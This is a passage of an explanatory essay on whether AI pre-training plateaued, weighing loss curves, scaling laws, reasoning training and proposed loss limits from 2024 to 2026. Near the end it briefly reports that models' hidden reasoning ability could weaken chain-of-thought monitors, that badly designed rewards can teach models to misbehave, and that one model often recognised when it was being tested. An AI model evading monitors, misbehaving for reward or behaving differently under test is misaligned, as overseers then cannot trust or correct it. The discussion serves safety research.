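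Epoch AI's estimates explain why OpenAI turned to new reasoning techniques, which could cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by about ten times. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind. The saving varies by test and would be small for factual knowledge. Still, GPT-4.5 is a strong example of a plateau in value for money but a weak example of a plateau in abilities.

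### What OpenAI's team said about the loss

On release day, Chen denied that returns had declined, telling Kantrowitz, "We are seeing the same returns." He said OpenAI had predicted the model's performance from that of all its earlier models. Under a scaling law, "the same returns" can only mean the expected gain for each tenfold increase rather than for each dollar.

The team that trained GPT-4.5 discussed it with Altman in a recorded conversation in April 2025, which Lockwood quotes at length in *GPT 4.5*. One speaker named two defining features of GPT models: developers can predict the test loss, and a lower loss makes the models more intelligent in ways that are hard to pin down. The best test text was OpenAI's internal code, because the team knew that it was not on the internet and so could not have been in the training data. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made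 summary with quotations, a speaker also expected scaling laws to "probably keep going for a long time".

These statements are evidence against a plateau in loss, but they would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published the predicted and final losses, as it did for GPT-4. The speakers also had an interest in defending the product, although by April the company was already phasing it out.

One of them said that computing power had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but that from GPT-4.5 onwards the team was "much more data bound" for some aspects of the data. He thought it foolish to predict a wall, and expected researchers to accumulate small improvements in how much a model learns from the same text, "10% here, 20% there". This supports Sutskever's explanation better than it supports the word "plateaued", because high-quality text had become a limit on the largest runs while the loss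 was still falling as predicted.

The discussion also confirms the reports of hardware trouble. No single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several, and failures were frequent at first because the chips were new. A bug in the summing function of PyTorch, the software library the training code used, caused occasional crashes, as rare as once in a thousand steps. Fixing it solved several problems that had seemed unrelated. At one point the projected finish was two years away, and the team had to speed up the training while it was running. These problems explain much of the delay, but not a smaller gain in the finished model.

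### Claude 3.5 Opus

Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus. It had promised the model for "later this year", but by October 2024 it had removed those words from its website. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had decided to show only models that were available and benchmarked.

SemiAnalysis offered a different explanation on 11 December. Patel and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that it had scaled as expected. They said Anthropic kept it in-house to write synthetic data and score answers for the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model released in October. By their account, Sonnet became much better at little extra running cost, so selling Opus made no economic sense. They named no source for these claims.

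Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* argued that this account came closer to confirming Bloomberg's story than to refuting it, since in both, Anthropic trained a large model and chose not to sell it. Anthropic already charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus, compared with $15 for Sonnet, and OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription. If 3.5 Opus had been dramatically better, some customers would have paid for it. The argument is persuasive, although a company short of chips might prefer to use even a very good model for its own research.

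In January 2025, Amodei appeared to reject SemiAnalysis's story. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial of the Opus rumour. But Amodei wrote that Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier, which fits the original June 2024 version, whereas SemiAnalysis had written about the October version. His statement may therefore not apply to SemiAnalysis's claim.

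Whichever account is right, Bloomberg's source complained that the model improved too little for its size and cost. That supports the claim that value for money had plateaued. It might also mean that abilities fell below the trend, but SemiAnalysis contradicts this and neither side published a score. Nobody reported anything about the model's loss.

### Gemini 2.0

The disappointing Gemini model was probably Gemini 2.0. The Verge had also reported that Gemini 2.0 was missing internal targets. Google announced it in December 2024, beginning with Flash, the smallest version, which beat the previous generation's mid-sized model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on key benchmarks. A larger Gemini 2.0 Pro followed in early 2025. Google never released a 2.0 version of Ultra, its largest size, which it had last offered in the first generation.

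Google may have trained a large model that was not worth selling and passed its best results down to smaller ones, or it may have chosen to concentrate on models that were cheap to run. Both explanations fit this pattern equally well. Google did not disclose its targets or the size of the run that missed them, so it is unclear from the reports whether loss, abilities or value for money had levelled off.

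## What pre-training delivered in 2025 and 2026

After the disappointing runs of 2024, the laboratories put much more effort into reinforcement learning, which soon brought larger gains than bigger base models had. Base models began to improve quickly again in 2026. Late that year OpenAI and Anthropic published loss figures for their models; Sutskever had not given Reuters any such figures.

### Gains on an unchanged base model

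OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret, but the general method is simple. The model gets problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations with known solutions or coding tasks with tests. It writes several attempts at each problem, including its reasoning, and the program scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over many problems, the model picks up habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as checking its work. Longer thinking also helps training because, as CFG noted, it gives the model more correct answers to learn from.

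Reinforcement learning works only if the base model sometimes succeeds. If a model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, it will solve about 81 percent of the problems at least once. If the chance is one in a thousand, it will solve fewer than 2 percent. A stronger base model therefore reduces the compute that reinforcement learning needs and lets it work on harder problems. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pre-training as giving a model its knowledge and post-training as letting the model use it.

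Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the clearest comparison of pre-training loss and model capability in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared each base model's loss with the finished model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index puts model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

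The Chinese news site 凤凰网 lists the figures from Kaplan's charts in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies measured loss on different data, so losses in the table can be compared only within the same company.

| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
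| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which suggests the same or a very similar base model, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher. o3 adds another 6.5 points with hardly any change in loss. GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pre-training run, scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The larger run clearly helped, but reasoning training raised scores more. The three Claude Sonnet models also have the same loss, and most of their improvement came with Claude 3.7, the first of them with an extended thinking mode.

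Reasoning models write far more before they answer, so their gains reflect extra test-time compute as well as reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had newer post-training than GPT-4o, so its 10-point gain did not come from pre-training alone.

Overall progress sped up at about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and dated the change to April 2024. o1 came out that September, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

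In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration happened only at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, each company got one large speedup from it, which would be a reason not to expect the method to keep accelerating progress.

### GPT-5 and Gemini 3

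Given these returns, OpenAI had little reason to make GPT-5 a larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and explained that extra money achieved more in post-training. OpenAI never disclosed the compute. If the estimate is right, GPT-5 is evidence about value for money, but it cannot show whether a larger base model would have performed better.

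Google provided the main counterexample in November 2025. Oriol Vinyals, who co-wrote the 2014 translation paper with Sutskever and helped lead the Gemini project, said that better pre-training had brought a large gain in Gemini 3. Vinyals was well placed to know, but he was also promoting his employer's product. The finished model was strong, with a score of 154 on Epoch AI's index and an uncertainty range of about 152 to 158. But the score also depends on post-training, and Google published neither the loss nor the compute. "Better" pre-training could mean a larger run, better text or a better design.

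### The loss figures of 2026

Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) plots the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR's range is 4 to 10, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

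Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Sutskever spoke to Reuters in the middle of the slow period, which is the closest thing to a public record of the plateau.

But a flat loss over time doesn't show that more compute has stopped lowering loss, because few models of those years used much more compute than GPT-4. The clear exception, GPT-4.5, had a loss 0.028 below GPT-4o's. Outsiders can't judge whether that drop was as large as the scaling laws predicted, because OpenAI did not publish the losses of smaller models trained in the same way.

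Part of the flat period may come from the way OpenAI measured loss. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. If a model's errors on a line of code add up to 10, its average loss is 0.83 when the line contains 12 tokens and 1.0 when it contains 10. An uncorrected chart would therefore understate GPT-4o's improvement. The tokenizer change would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

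If the acceleration is real, it may partly reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and unused computing power all at once. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the trouble reported in 2024 was real but fixable, and the pace of 2026 might not last.

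Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on 4 December. They contain one flat stretch, from June 2024 to February 2025, but the three Sonnet models of those months may have shared a base model. 凤凰网 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026, which the figures only partly support. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or by about 0.020 a year. The models Anthropic released after that are too few and too close together to show a clear change. Loss fell faster in its unreleased models of August, September and November (0.238, 0.231 and 0.225), by roughly 0.04 a year from Mythos Preview. That rate may be too high, because Anthropic probably finished Mythos Preview some time before announcing it. METR also found the acceleration less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI, according to Techkoll.

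Scaling laws predict shrinking gains, so to sustain even a steady yearly fall, Anthropic must have increased compute faster and faster, improved its methods, or both.

Raschka took OpenAI's chart as confirmation that pre-training is not plateauing. That is right for loss in 2026, but the chart doesn't support the same claim about the previous three years. He also wanted the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Neither company published one, so outsiders cannot tell from the curves how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

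### Better methods and larger runs

Kaplan says algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. tmychow estimates that GPT-4.5, whose training run had disappointed OpenAI, took 2.5 × 10^26, so Anthropic was building far more capable models with less than half the compute.

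Kaplan did not give a figure for each model, so Anthropic's runs may still have grown considerably while staying below 10^26. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it, even when no single training run is very large.

Anthropic had a political reason to publish the number. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations as a threshold for regulating advanced models. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25, and its disclosure supports the argument that the current threshold misses capable models.

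An outside estimate makes Kaplan's account plausible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the basis of the Epoch index, estimates that AI methods become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a level of ability that took 2.5 × 10^26 operations to reach in one year would take about 4 × 10^25 in the next. But benchmark scores depend on everything a developer does to a model, so this figure does not isolate gains from pre-training.

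Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains due to better data from those due to better training recipes. Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutskever the year before, and Jerry Han took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods improved it 3.7-fold.

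The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, so multiplying their gains gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is much less than sixfold a year, but the experiment left out post-training and the companies' secret methods. Its largest runs also used only 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26.

Patel and Han's result makes Sutskever's worry about data more serious in one respect. If pre-training has improved mainly through better text, progress could stall once developers have selected the best of a fixed supply, unless synthetic data can extend that supply. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, and said they had no active reason to expect a stall.

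Careful selection may also help large models less than small ones. A strict filter leaves less text, so a large model has to be trained on it dozens of times, and Patel and Han cite evidence that this works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality. They add that leading models may be trained on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. At 100 times the ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 200 trillion tokens, two thirds of Epoch AI's central estimate of the usable stock. Developers who train this way could run short of text at a much lower level of compute than the Chinchilla ratio implies.

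Separating methods from scale is also difficult in principle. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example involving mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10^20 operations, but four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher comparing the two in a large run would credit the fourfold gain to the method, but a company that stayed at small scale would never have obtained it. Patel and Han think the main value of better model designs was to make very large runs possible, since many things break as models and computer clusters grow.

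OpenAI's gains in 2026 probably came from both pre-training and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. According to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, a blog post by the software company Vellum, the model's training run was OpenAI's largest and used more than 100,000 processors. If this is correct, OpenAI had again decided that a record run was worth its cost. But the number of processors is not enough to calculate the total compute or how much of it went to pre-training.

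### The proposal to limit loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support his proposal that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He regards a language model as a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to about 1.30 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 to about 1.10.

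*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in compression. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model had already reached 0.732. OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later at the 2026 rate of improvement, or about a year and a half later at the earlier rate.

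The proposed limit on loss makes sense only if pre-training still makes models more capable. If loss had stopped falling, developers would never reach the limit, and if loss no longer affected what models could do, limiting it would offer little protection. Pachocki's position is therefore nearly the opposite of the claim that pre-training has plateaued. He also had access to OpenAI's unpublished results, and Sutskever no longer did.

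Some of the evidence for his view comes from OpenAI's research. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models' ability to reason without writing down the steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training. This matters for safety because many monitoring systems read a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. The ability seems to depend on the base model in particular, but the finding is a correlation, and newer models differ from older ones in more than their loss.

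Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for research and forecasting but opposes using it as the main limit. He argues that a model with low loss is probably capable, but that one with higher loss may be capable too. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index.

Developers could also easily raise their measured loss without making the finished product much worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls near the end of training. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, so a per-token limit would affect the companies differently unless someone corrected for the difference.

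A strict limit might also encourage companies to apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Kaplan thinks this could be less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. He compared four Claude models post-trained at the same time. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He called the evidence preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with other measures, including an index of finished models' abilities.

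The fall in OpenAI's loss accelerated in 2026, but the rise in the index did not. The index rose by 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, when loss hardly changed. In the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, but the index rose more slowly, by 27.4 points. Three METR researchers suggested in a preliminary note, reported by Techkoll, that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Getting better at this could have raised the earlier reasoning models' scores without changing the loss, while more of the later progress may have come from pre-training. This would reconcile the two measures, but the researchers offered it only as a possible explanation.
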